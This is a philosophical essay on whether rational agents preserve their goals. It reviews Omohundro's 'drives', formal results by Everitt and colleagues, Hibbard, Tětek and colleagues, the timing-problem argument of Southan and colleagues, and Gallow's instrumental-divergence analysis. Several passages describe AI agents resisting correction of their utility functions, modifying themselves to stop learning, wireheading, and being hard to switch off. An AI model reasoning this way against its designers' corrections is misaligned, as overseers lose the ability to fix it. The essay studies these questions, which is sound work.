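This is the usual case for goal preservation, the thesis that a rational agent will tend to keep its goals because keeping them helps it achieve them. The argument does not depend on the agent wanting to stay the same. An agent that cared only about planting trees would have a reason to keep caring about that, because it would plant fewer if it stopped.

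The conclusion depends on the later self doing something that the agent now minds. If the child in the joke came to like spinach, he would eat it, as he predicts. But he doesn't object to eating spinach if he enjoys it, so the argument gives him no reason to avoid the change. The argument applies mainly to preferences that the agent wants satisfied even if it stops having them.

### Gandhi's pill and the book-loving machine

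Writers on artificial intelligence often illustrate the argument by imagining that someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want anyone to be murdered, and he knows what the pill does. If he took it, he would murder people, and more people would die than if he refused. He might be perfectly content as a murderer, but that wouldn't help his victims. He refuses because taking the pill would lead to a much worse outcome by his present preferences.

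The argument holds only other things being equal, because an agent's present preferences can sometimes favour changing them. erratio, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, imagined a pill that would make murder seem acceptable to Gandhi but leave his other values alone, and asked whether anything could persuade him to take it. Suppose he is the only person who can kill a researcher who is about to complete a disastrous AI. He expects the AI to kill a million people, and expects to kill three himself if he takes the pill, including the researcher. His present preferences favour taking the pill if he wants as few people as possible to die by violence, but they favour refusing it if he wants above all never to kill anyone himself.

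*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) applies the argument to machines. It claims that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect their utility functions from modification unless someone explicitly counteracts this tendency. This is one of several tendencies that Omohundro calls "drives".

*AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk he gave on the paper in March 2008, explains why a machine that can rewrite its own software should do so carefully. A more efficient algorithm will help the machine for the rest of its existence, but a rewrite that subtly altered its goals would make it behave badly, by its present standards, for just as long. He therefore expected such machines to study themselves closely before changing anything, and to make their goals explicit so that later versions could go on serving them. He imagined a book-loving agent that takes a malicious arsonist's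 suggestion and ends up with the goal of burning books. This would be worse for its original goal than losing interest in books, because the agent would now be working against that goal.

Omohundro did not think forbidding self-modification would work. If designers gave a machine a revulsion against changing its own code, it might build another machine to run the improved code for it. But he thought a machine able to modify itself would do so to pursue its goals better, and would keep the goals themselves except in a few odd cases.

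### Three ways of valuing the future

Omohundro's argument is informal, and it is not obvious how an agent must be built for the argument to apply. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) stated it mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent.

In their model, the agent acts and then makes an observation at each time step. A utility function *u* assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the history so far, which is the record of everything the agent has done and observed. The agent discounts future utility by a factor γ between 0 and 1 per step. If γ is 0.9, a unit of utility is worth 0.9 units now if it comes one step later, and 0.81 if it comes two steps later.

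So far this is standard. The new feature is that every action has two parts:

*a*<sub>t</sub> = (*ă*<sub>t</sub>, *u*<sub>t+1</sub>)

Here *ă*<sub>t</sub> is what the agent does in the world, such as moving a chess piece, and *u*<sub>t+1</sub> is the utility function it will have at the next step. If it chooses *u*<sub>t+1</sub> = *u*<sub>t</sub>, it keeps its current preferences. In a second version of the model, the agent chooses its next policy, the rule by which it selects actions. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate the agent's powers in both versions by letting it make any modification at any time. If an agent with unlimited power to change itself would refrain from using it, a less capable agent of the same kind should refrain too.

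They then defined three ways of valuing an action, which they called hedonistic, ignorant and realistic. Here *h*<sub>k</sub> is the history up to and including step *k*.

Hedonistic: E<sub>ig</sub>[ Σ<sub>k≥t</sub> γ<sup>k−t</sup> *u*<sub>k+1</sub>(*h*<sub>k</sub>) ]

Ignorant: E<sub>ig</sub>[ Σ<sub>k≥t</sub> γ<sup>k−t</sup> *u*<sub>t</sub>(*h*<sub>k</sub>) ]

Realistic: E<sub>re</sub>[ Σ<sub>k≥t</sub> γ<sup>k−t</sup> *u*<sub>t</sub>(*h*<sub>k</sub>) ]

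All three are sums of discounted expected utility. A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have by then, *u*<sub>k+1</sub>, while ignorant and realistic agents judge every step by their current utility function, *u*<sub>t</sub>. The subscripts on E show how the agent predicts its own behaviour. With E<sub>ig</sub>, it assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions even if it modifies itself. With E<sub>re</sub>, it takes into account that a modified self will act differently.

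The paper's example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for winning. The interface has a bug: by typing a certain command instead of a move, the program can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

Suppose, for example, that the program will play two games, a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and γ is 0.9. The program wins 60% of the games it tries to win. It will try to win the first game whether or not it enters the command, which it can do as that game ends. If it enters the command, it will have no reason to prefer one move to another in the second game, and its chance of winning that game will drop to 10%.

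| Agent | Value of keeping *u* | Value of replacing *u* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.14 | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.14 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.14 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.14 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.69 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic program enters the command because its new utility function will give both games the maximum score, even if it loses them. Everitt and colleagues proved that, for any hedonistic agent, no policy is better than one that always selects a utility function returning 1 for everything. The agent's behavior after that is harder to predict. In the worst case it cares only about surviving to keep receiving its perfect score, and could be hard to stop. In a milder case it doesn't mind being switched off.

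The doctor reasoned hedonistically when he told the vegetarian that she would be happy with beef. The problem with his advice was that her utilities before and after the pill were on different scales. The formal model avoids this problem only by giving every utility function the same range, from 0 to 1. That is a convenient assumption about machines, but it doesn't provide a way to compare her concern for cattle with her later pleasure in steak.

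The ignorant program sees no difference between its options, since it expects to play its usual game either way. It might therefore enter the command by accident or for some trivial reason. An ignorant Gandhi would understand murder and think it terrible, but it wouldn't occur to him that the pill could affect what he does. Everitt and colleagues suggest that agents designed as if their actions could never affect themselves will typically be ignorant in this way. One of their examples of self-modification is a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its own computer. An ignorant rover would see the rock as an obstacle without recognising that hitting it could impair its judgement.

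The realistic program keeps its utility function because it foresees that changing it would mean losing the second game. The general theorem is that if an agent starts with the best policy by the realistic standard, whatever it later turns itself into will choose actions just as good, by the original utility function, as the original agent would have chosen. The proof treats choosing a successor as part of choosing an action. If a successor would act worse in some situation that might arise, choosing it has a lower value than staying the same. An optimal agent won't choose it, so its next self acts optimally too, and the same reasoning applies to that self.

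The theorem allows an agent to change itself in some ways. A realistic agent may rewrite itself to run faster if it would make the same decisions. It may also accept a successor that would behave badly in situations that its own choices will never bring about. Everitt and colleagues admitted that it is nearly a tautology that realistic agents do well by their original utility functions, since that is what the realistic value measures. The informal argument is nearly a tautology too. Once we accept that Gandhi judges the pill by his present ranking and foresees the murders, hardly anything remains to prove. It is harder to establish which agents meet these conditions.

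### An earlier proof

Hibbard (2012) had already proved a version of the result in *Model-based Utility Functions*. He was worried about agents that deceive themselves by tampering with their own observations, so he proposed a kind of utility function that would give them no motive to do so. He also proved that such an agent would not change its utility function to one that would permit self-deception (Proposition 4).

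The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at some point the agent could do strictly better by adopting another policy. Then, after at least one possible next observation, the other policy must make a better choice than the agent's own policy would. But the agent's own policy, by definition, always makes the best choice available, including the choice of what policy to follow next. So no other policy can be strictly better.

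This shows that no modification is an improvement, but it doesn't exclude modifications that are exactly as good as staying the same. Hibbard excluded those by assuming that the agent changes only for a strict improvement. He thought this reasonable because there is no point in making the effort to change for no gain.

Everitt and colleagues dropped this assumption and let the agent settle ties in any way. They proved that *every* optimal policy for a realistic agent is essentially non-modifying, while Hibbard had proved only that one such policy exists. They also pointed out that his statement is true of ignorant agents. In the chess example, both options are worth 1.14 to the ignorant program, so under Hibbard's rule it would leave itself alone. But it would enter the command if doing so saved a little effort. The program is safe only because it has no incentive to change, and it doesn't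 understand what the command would do.

Hibbard also explained why an agent of this kind can still learn. It improves its predictions by looking back at what has happened, because judging a new way of predicting the world by looking ahead would mean relying on its existing predictions. So an agent can revise its beliefs constantly while keeping its utility function, just as the man who heard that the restaurant had lost its cook changed his mind about dinner without changing his tastes.

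### What the agent has to be like

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists three conditions for the argument to hold. The agent must use a model of the world to predict future scenarios and judge them by its current utility function. It must be able to predict how a modification will affect its later policy. Its utility function must not endorse the modification. The review calls these assumptions non-trivial, and several common designs violate at least one.

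Many reinforcement-learning systems, which learn by trial and error from a reward signal, are model-free. They learn which actions have tended to earn reward and favour those actions, rather than predicting outcomes and ranking them. If such a program typed the chess command by chance and received a high reward, it would become more likely to type it again, without ever predicting whether it would win its future games.

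Foresight also fails in Q-learning, another common method, which estimates the value of each action as if the agent will act optimally from then on. An agent trained this way ignores the possibility that its software may change, much as the ignorant chess program does. People can make the same mistake. A student who takes a job in finance and assumes it won't affect her values isn't choosing whether to keep them. The realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues, by contrast, know exactly what each modification would do. The paper leaves open how to extend the theory to agents that have to learn this, as any real agent must.

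An agent can also want to change its preferences. Omohundro gave the deliberately strange example of an agent whose utility is the total time for which its stored utility function has the value zero. This agent does best by replacing that function with zero. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) makes a similar exception for an artificial general intelligence that gets utility directly from changing its utility function. A more familiar human case is the unwilling addict, who wants to stop craving the drug.

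These cases are all consistent with the four-step argument. Miller and colleagues state the rule behind it: a rational agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects to be better off as a result, judged by its current utility function. They add that the change puts the later self's interests out of line with the present self's, so the agent can expect to be better off only under some special condition, such as other agents treating it better if it changed. Omohundro's two remaining exceptions also involve special conditions. An agent might free some memory by deleting a part of its utility function that it never expects to use, or it might deter an attacker by acquiring a taste for revenge.

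Whether an agent has reason to refuse a change also depends on what its preferences are about. Omohundro considered a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its utility is the number in the register, it can do very well by increasing the number and never playing, but if its utility depends on the games it wins, a false number is worth nothing to it. Similarly, a person who wanted only to feel satisfied would have no reason to refuse a pill that made everything satisfying. Judging by her present ranking, as the argument requires, she would give up nearly all her other preferences. Most people who hesitate over such a pill presumably want some things besides satisfaction.

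An agent that keeps its utility function fixed can still cheat by corrupting the evidence the function uses. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't cover an agent that tampers with the chessboard program to make it report wins that never happened.

### Agents that make small mistakes

The theorem also assumes that the agent always chooses the best action and knows everything relevant about the world. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied agents that fall slightly short of this. They found that such agents preserve their goals almost perfectly with some kinds of imperfection but not with others.

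Consider first an agent that knows exactly what it wants and how the world works, but doesn't always choose the best action. It may settle for one whose expected utility is up to ε below the best, where ε is a small number. Suppose it is thinking of turning itself into something that will go wrong at step *t* and lose δ units of utility from then on, measured from that step. Because the agent discounts the future, at step 1 it counts this as a loss of only γ<sup>t−1</sup>δ. It may accept any loss up to ε, so it may accept this one if

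δ ≤ ε / γ<sup>t−1</sup>

The right-hand side grows exponentially with *t*. The only other limit is that the agent can't lose more than all the utility available from step *t* onwards, which is at most 1/(1 − γ). The worst expected loss at step *t* is therefore

min( ε / γ<sup>t−1</sup>, 1/(1 − γ) )

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, an agent can lose at most 10 units. Its worst possible loss is 0.1 at step 1, about 1 at step 23 and the full 10 by step 45. An agent that cares less about the future can deteriorate sooner. If γ is 0.5, it has only 2 units to lose, but it could lose them all by step 6. Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to these limits.

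An agent that always chooses the best action by its own standard, but whose utility function is wrong by at most *e* at any step, loses at most 2*e*/(1 − γ) compared with an agent that has the right utility function. With *e* = 0.005 and γ = 0.9, this bound is again 0.1, but here it is still 0.1 at step 45 and at step 1,000. Tětek and colleagues prove similar results for agents with slightly wrong beliefs or a slightly wrong discount factor. All these agents lose some utility because of their errors, but being able to modify themselves doesn't make the loss grow.

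An agent that always follows a slightly mistaken standard stays stable because it protects that standard as carefully as a perfect agent would protect a correct one. A judge who always lives up to a slightly mistaken idea of fairness would refuse any change that made him less fair by his own standard, so in thirty years his rulings will be wrong by the same small amount. A second judge knows exactly what fairness requires but lets small things go. He might ignore a habit that will make him corrupt in thirty years, because the habit seems small when its effects are so far off. Once he is corrupt, he may let serious things go too.

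This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every agent with small lapses will decline this way. They assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that nobody outside will correct it. How serious the decline is also depends on why the agent discounts. If it really cares much less about the distant future, it never loses more than ε by the standard it had at step 1, so it has little to regret. But designers might add discounting only because planning far ahead takes too much computation. They would then care about step 45 as much as step 1, and the agent would not be protecting what they care about.

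The result weakens the inference from ideal agents to real ones. Gandhi can easily refuse because a single pill would do enormous damage, which even a careless pacifist would notice. An imperfect agent would find it harder to refuse a series of small pills, or a change that does little harm soon but a lot later.

### When the change removes the objection too

The doctor's pill would also remove the vegetarian's second-order preference not to become callous. If she has a preference about that preference, he can add an ingredient to remove it too, and so on indefinitely. She would have no objection once the pill had worked, and he concludes that she has no real objection now.

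The objection worries people who otherwise share the agent's reluctance to change its preferences. Someone may feel sure he would press a button to stop others from altering his values, yet think he couldn't justify pressing it, because they could also alter any higher preference he appealed to.

But the vegetarian has to decide before she takes the pill, while she still objects to eating meat and can foresee that she would eat it. The doctor has described only how she would feel afterwards. The fact that his extra ingredients would also change her second-order preferences doesn't show that her present reasons are mistaken, and from her point of view it makes the pill worse. Without those ingredients, she might be disgusted with herself after a week of steaks and look for an antidote, whereas with them she would go on eating beef.

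An agent can refuse to change its preferences without having second-order preferences, which are preferences about its own preferences. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, utility depends on what the agent does in the world and what it observes, not on which utility function it has, so a chess program in this model has no second-order preferences. The realistic version of the program, which predicts how a change would affect its later play and judges the result by its current utility function, still declines to enter a command that would replace that function, because it would then win fewer games. Everitt and colleagues count this as an advantage, since designers don't have to build in a penalty for self-modification that might also discourage harmless improvements.

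The doctor might instead ask why she should use her present preferences at all. He could argue that her later self has the better claim to decide what the future should be like, because that self will have to live in it. This is a serious view, and it amounts to rejecting the argument's second premise, at least for choices that affect her later life. One answer is that her present ranking can already give her later self's wishes as much weight as she thinks they deserve. That may be a lot when the choice affects only her own dinner, and much less when it affects cattle.

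The fact that an agent decides before her preferences change doesn't refute someone who thinks her later preferences count whether or not she cares about them now. It explains how she can consistently refuse a change even though she would no longer object once it was made, but he can accept that. They disagree about which preferences should guide a choice, and the argument for goal preservation assumes an answer to that question.

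The argument doesn't show that an agent's present preferences are good. Suppose someone offers a contented murderer a pill that would make him a pacifist. He expects that he would then kill fewer people, ranks that outcome lower, and refuses by the same reasoning that leads Gandhi to refuse a pill that would make him want to kill. If Gandhi had taken his pill, he would refuse the antidote. The argument supports keeping whatever preferences the agent has when it chooses. It gives the murderer's victims no reason to respect his refusal, and it doesn't help a person who doubts her values decide whether to trust them.

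The argument also gives her no reason to avoid experiences that might change her mind by teaching her something. If she visits a farm and finds that the cattle live better than she thought, she may start eating beef without caring any less about animal suffering. And if she did lose that concern, the argument would give her no reason to bring it back. It covers only what she should choose while she still has the concern, so it doesn't settle whether dropping it would have been irrational.

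The argument applies whatever the agent's preferences are, which is a practical problem for designers of artificial agents. Everitt and colleagues point out that if designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function and later try to correct it, the agent will resist. If they design its utility function to change as it learns what people value, the agent may modify itself to stop learning, because further learning would change its current utility function. It may also stop exploring its surroundings if exploration lowers its expected utility, even when its designers want it to explore in case its picture of the world is wrong.

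## Whether dropping a goal is irrational

Suppose the vegetarian takes the doctor's pill. She hasn't changed her mind about cattle, nobody has paid her, and she knows she will be eating beef by the weekend. The argument for keeping one's preferences explains why she could reasonably have refused, but it is less clear that accepting was irrational.

Refusing a change can be rationally permitted, rationally required, or merely likely, and people easily confuse the three. Someone who likes tea and coffee equally may order tea, but doesn't have to. If the café serves tea faster, he probably will. Defenders of goal preservation usually state it as a claim about what rational agents are likely to do. But they often support it by saying that an agent would be irrational to let its goals go, which is a claim about what rationality requires.

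### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. They dispute part of the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different ultimate goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones, because these are useful for most ends. These intermediate goals are usually said to include surviving, acquiring resources and keeping one's goals.

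They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. Other philosophers call means-rationality instrumental rationality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines it in nearly the same words. The convergence thesis concerns only means-rationality. Its defenders want it to cover agents whatever their goals, so they can't say that an agent should keep a goal because the goal is good.

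We can set out the argument in five steps.

1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has.
2. An agent that drops a goal need not have neglected any required means while it had the goal.
3. Once the agent has dropped the goal, the goal is no longer its own, and means-rationality no longer requires the agent to pursue it.
4. So there need be no time at which the agent fails to take a required means to a goal it has.
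5. So dropping a goal is not in itself means-irrational.

In one example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to drop this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a friend's cake. She isn't irrational on Monday, because nobody offers her cake, or on Tuesday, because she no longer has the goal. Turning down the cake would have been irrational if she had kept the goal.

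The conclusion fits much of ordinary life. A man who gives up learning Welsh stops buying grammar books, and it would be odd to accuse him of choosing bad means to speaking Welsh. Means-rationality can even require people to give up goals. Paul, in *Rational powers and inaction*, discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's principle that when an instrumentally rational agent realises she can't achieve all her ends together, she abandons at least one.

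Philosophers also disagree about what the requirement in step 1 demands. On a "wide-scope" reading, an agent can comply by either taking the means or giving up the end. On a "narrow-scope" reading, she must take the means, but only while she has the end. Both readings support step 3. Step 2 is harder to defend, because keeping the goal may itself have been one of the necessary means.

### What the argument grants

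Southan and his co-authors accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that an agent can have good instrumental reason to keep it. They don't predict that rational agents will drop their goals.

Their argument also doesn't depend on the doctor's promise that the vegetarian will be content. It would apply even to an agent with no feelings, since its only claim is that after dropping a goal, the agent has no goal that it is failing to pursue.

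Someone who drops a goal may still make another kind of mistake. If a widower's allotment is the one thing that gets him out of the house, giving up gardening may be bad for him. If the vegetarian believes eating beef is wrong, she has a moral reason not to turn herself into someone who will eat it. These reasons don't support the convergence thesis, which is meant to cover agents that have neither well-being nor moral beliefs.

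In an online discussion of the paper, Southan imagined an altruist called Ally, who treats everyone's interests as her own, and an egoist called Egon, who cares only about his own. Southan doubted that he would accept any reason given for why both should protect their goals. Ally might have good moral reasons to keep hers, but those reasons would hardly justify Egon in keeping his.

So the doctor can't use the timing problem to persuade the vegetarian to take the pill. At most, the problem shows that she could take it without being means-irrational. That gives her no reason to take it, and she is just as free to refuse.

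### Deciding while one still has the goal

The obvious reply is that an agent still has a goal when it decides to drop it. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button today. She paints half the wall, doesn't press the button, and never finishes.

Marian is rational throughout, by the reasoning of the timing problem. She paints on the first day, and she no longer wants a blue wall on the second. A critic will say she went wrong when she decided not to press the button. She still wanted the whole wall to be blue then, and she knew it wouldn't be unless she pressed the button.

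Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational for someone to ensure that they will later lack the means to a goal, as Marian would if she gave away her only brush. But they make an exception when the means they will lack is the goal itself. If Marian loses the goal and the wall stays unfinished, she will not be failing at any goal she has at that time.

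The critic can answer that Marian is means-irrational if she doesn't take the means she knows she needs, whether or not she achieves her goal. She might do everything right and have rain ruin the paint, or do nothing and have a neighbour finish the wall. On the first day she needs to press the button but doesn't.

This reply seems strong, and the exception is hard to limit. Suppose Marian throws away her brush at noon and decides at one o'clock not to press the button. She will never fail at a goal while she still has it. If that excuses her for not pressing the button, it should also excuse her for throwing away the brush. If throwing away the brush was wrong because the wall couldn't be finished without it, then not pressing the button was wrong for the same reason.

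Similarly, suppose a father wants his children to have money after his death, but he never posts his life insurance form. By the time they go without, he is dead and has no goals. Nobody would say that this makes his carelessness rational. Southan and colleagues could agree, since posting a form is an ordinary means to a goal. But then they can't justify their exception just by pointing out that the failure comes after the goal has gone. They need to show that a goal differs from a brush or a form in a relevant way.

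One way to defend the difference is to compare goals with promises. The rule that people should keep their promises doesn't require anyone to make promises. Similarly, people may be required to serve their goals without being required to have any. The comparison fails once a promise exists, because a person can release herself from a goal but not normally from a promise. Her ability to release herself from a goal may be what makes the timing problem attractive.

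How the goal ends also matters. If Ronya drops her goal by making up her mind, she may never both have the goal and have decided against it. Marian, however, still has her goal all afternoon after deciding to let it go. Paul quotes Tenenbaum's view that, at a minimum, an agent is irrational if she is pursuing an end and knowingly fails to pursue some means sufficient for it. This seems to apply to Marian, who is still painting, but perhaps not to Ronya. The timing problem is therefore more convincing for an ordinary change of mind than for a pill that takes effect overnight.

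### Failing by the goal and failing by one's own goal

Suppose that on Monday night Ronya wants to turn down cake as seldom as possible, and her friend will offer her some on each of the next five days. She will turn down none of the offers if she keeps this goal and all five if she drops it, so dropping it is clearly worse by the goal she has that night.

Defending the paper, Southan replied that Ronya would then fail by *the* goal but never by *her* goal, so she has no failures that matter either way. Whether this is right depends on what she wanted on Monday. If she wanted to eat cake only for as long as eating cake was her goal, her preference was conditional on its own persistence, like the wish to swim at moonrise, and she lost nothing by refusing the five slices.

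But the vegetarian's preference is unconditional. After the pill she won't be failing at any goal she has, but her aim before taking it was to spare the cattle, not to avoid failure. The timing problem seems convincing for many conditional goals and much less so for unconditional ones.

The two sides also disagree about what rationality requires. For Southan and his co-authors, an agent is means-rational as long as it avoids certain failures. It could do so by having no goals at all, though they don't recommend this. Expected utility theory requires an agent to choose the available act that is best by its present utilities. Suppose a blue wall has a utility of 10 for Marian, pressing the button has a utility of −1, and she is sure to finish the wall if she presses it.

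EU(press) = 10 − 1 = 9

EU(don't press) = 0

Expected utility theory requires Marian to press the button, even though she won't miss the wall tomorrow. If pressing had a disutility of 12, she would have to drop the goal. So the theory requires an agent to refuse a change when refusing has the higher expected utility. A weaker theory of instrumental rationality, which only forbids neglecting the means to goals one still has, may permit either choice.

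A defender of the convergence thesis can therefore avoid the timing problem by adopting expected utility theory, as many writers on artificial intelligence do. But they then need a reason to think that rationality requires an agent to maximise expected utility as judged by its present preferences, because anyone who rejects that requirement will not accept the calculation as an answer.

### Whether an agent can have a goal without minding its loss

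Another objection is that something an agent would drop so easily was never really its goal. If an employee tells his boss that his goal is to finish a report, but has no wish to finish it, the boss may reasonably think he was lying. On this view, having a goal partly means having some tendency to choose acts that will bring it about, so an agent would not normally choose an act that it expects to prevent its goal.

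In the usual argument for goal preservation, a machine that makes paperclips and is wondering whether to preserve ecosystems instead should ask which choice would produce more paperclips (*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, 2021). *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes a stronger version, in which a machine fixated on maximising its utility function would *never* choose an act that it predicted would alter that function.

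These accounts explain why a machine of this design would keep its goal, but they don't show that an agent of another design would be irrational to drop its goal. The machine keeps its goal because of how it is built, and would do so whether or not rationality required it.

For Southan, a terminal goal is any goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. An agent may care about such a goal as deeply as Gandhi cares about avoiding murder, but Southan doesn't think it has to. If terminal goals required caring that deeply, the convergence thesis would cover only agents that resemble people in this respect, and its defenders want it to cover minds quite unlike ours.

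People do seem to have some goals of the shallower kind. A woman at a fair may spend ten minutes trying hard to win a coconut, but not mind if a friend distracts her and she forgets about it. It would be strange to say that winning the coconut was never her goal, but she has no reason to resist the distraction, because her goal is conditional on persistence. This example supports Southan against anyone who thinks that agents must protect every goal, but it doesn't show that the vegetarian could be equally relaxed about the pill.

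### Agents that look only one step ahead

Some readers took the timing problem to be about short-sighted agents. In one example, two paperclip machines each choose between acts A and B on the first of ten days. Both acts make 10 paperclips that day, but B also gives the machine the goal of baking cakes. A machine that keeps its goal will make another 10 paperclips on each of the remaining nine days.

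| What the machine counts | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips made today | 10 | 10 | Indifferent |
| Paperclips made over ten days | 100 | 10 | A |

If B made 11 paperclips on the first day, the short-sighted machine would choose B and lose its goal. The far-sighted machine would choose B only if B made more than 100. In Everitt and colleagues' model, the short-sighted machine is a realistic agent with a discount factor of zero, so it predicts that B will change its goal but gives no weight to the consequences.

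Only a very short-sighted agent would behave like this. A machine that also counted tomorrow's paperclips would compare 20 with 10 and choose A. It might still change its goal when doing so didn't affect either day's output, for example if it had run out of wire and couldn't get more until the day after tomorrow.

Southan rejects this reading of the argument. He and his co-authors aren't describing a particular utility function or predicting what an agent will choose, so how far ahead the agent looks doesn't matter to them. He has given a similar answer to readers who compared his agents with Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agents. The hedonistic agents want to change, whereas he and his co-authors use the timing problem to argue only that an agent wouldn't be irrational if it changed.

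This is a fair account of the argument, but the table still shows where the disagreement lies. On the first day, the far-sighted machine already has a goal that covers all ten days. If it chose B, it would give up 90 paperclips that it now wants. Anyone who calls that choice rational has to say that those paperclips stop mattering when the machine stops wanting them.

### How likely rational agents are to keep their desires

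Even if rationality doesn't require agents to keep their goals, most agents might keep them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) tries to work out how likely this is for an imaginary superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He represents her desires by a function *D* that gives each possible world *W* a number *D*(*W*), which is higher the better *W* satisfies her desires. He then assumes that her desires are drawn at random from all such functions.

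Gallow uses "at random" to mean, roughly, that we expect every world to satisfy Sia equally well, that she is as likely to like a world more than we expect as to like it less by the same amount, and that we can't infer how she ranks some worlds from how she ranks others. He also assumes that she is ideally rational and maximises expected utility. He counts a choice as "convergent" if Sia has more than a 1/*n* chance of making it when she has *n* options. This is a weak standard, since with five options, a choice that she makes 21% of the time would qualify.

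When Sia faces a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences, her randomly drawn desires are equally likely to favour either act, even if one would keep her alive and the other would destroy her. This is because reversing any set of desires that favours survival gives a set that favours destruction, and both sets are equally likely to be drawn.

When Sia has three or more options, she can have a small bias toward acts that leave less to chance. This happens if her desires follow a normal distribution and no two acts can lead to the same world. Suppose one act has a certain outcome, while each of two others is a lottery with four equally likely outcomes. The certain act is best for her about 40% of the time, and each lottery about 30%. A lottery's expected utility is the average of four random numbers, so it is seldom very high or very low. The certain act's utility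 is more often extreme, and Sia will choose that act when its utility is very high.

Some readers objected that single choices are irrelevant, because the convergence thesis is about agents putting themselves in a better position for later. Gallow replied that he had started with the easy cases and then extended the results to sequences of choices. He finds two further biases in sequences, one towards acts that leave more choices open later and one towards acts that preserve the agent's desires. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources.

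A small example shows how a bias towards preserving desires can arise. Suppose an agent can keep its desires or replace them with new ones drawn at random. If it keeps them, it will later choose between outcomes 1 and 2. If it replaces them, it will choose between outcomes 3 and 4. An agent that keeps its desires will get whichever of 1 and 2 it now prefers. An agent that replaces them is as likely to end up with the worse of 3 and 4 as with the better, so by its present desires it can expect only their average. If the present desires are independent and normally distributed, the probability that they favour keeping is

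P(keep) = 3/4 − arcsin(1/3)/(2π) ≈ 0.70

The probability rises to about 0.81 with three outcomes on each side and about 0.99 with ten, because the best of a larger set is further above the average. When the later self has more outcomes to choose from, it matters more that it chooses well by the agent's present standards.

The agent won't necessarily prefer to keep its desires, because it may happen to love an outcome that it can reach only by changing them. But suppose both options led to the same later choice between two outcomes, and the agent didn't care about the change itself. It would then be comparing the value of the better outcome with the average value of the two, so it would prefer to keep its desires unless it liked both outcomes equally.

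Gallow also gives a case where an agent must change its desires to satisfy them. Sia must repeatedly choose which of two buttons to press, and she wants to press the left one as often as possible. Each press makes her want only to press the other button. She could preserve her present desire by always pressing the right button, but then she would never do what she wants. So a maximiser will sometimes choose to alter its utility function, even if it is fixated on maximising that function.

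He also warns against inferring that an agent will pursue something just because it would be useful to have. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the risk of failure. The same applies to guarding a goal. Suppose keeping a goal is worth 10 to an agent, the goal has a 20% chance of drifting away, and a safeguard would lower that chance to 5%. The safeguard is worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5. If using it means giving up something worth 3, the agent should go without it, even though it would rather keep the goal.

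An agent with several goals also has to consider how they fit together. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out, in discussing self-preservation, that what serves one of an agent's goals may not serve all of them together. For example, a violinist would best protect her ambition by thinking about nothing else, but she may also want to see her children.

Gallow assumes that Sia judges the future by the desires she has when she chooses, so his finding doesn't refute the timing problem. Southan and his co-authors deny that means-rationality requires her to avoid a change on the basis of those desires. Their argument doesn't refute Gallow's finding either. If rationality permitted agents to keep or drop their goals, they might still nearly always keep them, perhaps because their designers built them to maximise a fixed utility function.

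Another participant in the discussion suggested that AI systems may well develop preferences that they protect, partly because people do and current systems seem to. Southan called this plausible but objected that the reasoning relies on more assumptions than the convergence thesis is supposed to need, and may not hold for an agent radically unlike those we know.

Treating an agent's desires as random is a large assumption. Gallow grants it for the sake of argument, though he thinks it is fair to object that an agent trained for a particular task is more likely to want to do that task than to have any other possible desire. The assumption fits people even less well. Asking the vegetarian why she gave up meat would be a better way to predict whether she will take the pill.

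## When changing a preference serves the preferences one has

Gallow's agent wanted to press the left button as often as possible, but the best it could do was let its desires change with every press. People can be in this position too. A woman wants to become a diplomat but finds foreign policy papers dull. She reads them only because the entrance exam covers them, and she reads too few. If she came to enjoy them for their own sake, she would read more and be more likely to pass.

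Like Helen, who gained by learning to enjoy a charitable man's company, she can justify the change by the preferences she has now. Suppose a diplomatic career is worth 20 to her, and liking the papers would raise her chance of passing from 30% to 50%. The change is then worth 0.2 × 20 = 4, not counting any pleasure she would get from the reading.

However, she may keep the new liking after it stops being useful. At present she wants to read the papers only as a means, so if she failed the examination she would stop the same day. If she had come to enjoy them, she might go on spending her evenings on fisheries treaties when she should be training for another job. Suppose this would be *L* units worse by her present ranking, and would happen only if she fails. The change is worthwhile if 0.5*L* is less than 4, which means *L* must be below 8.

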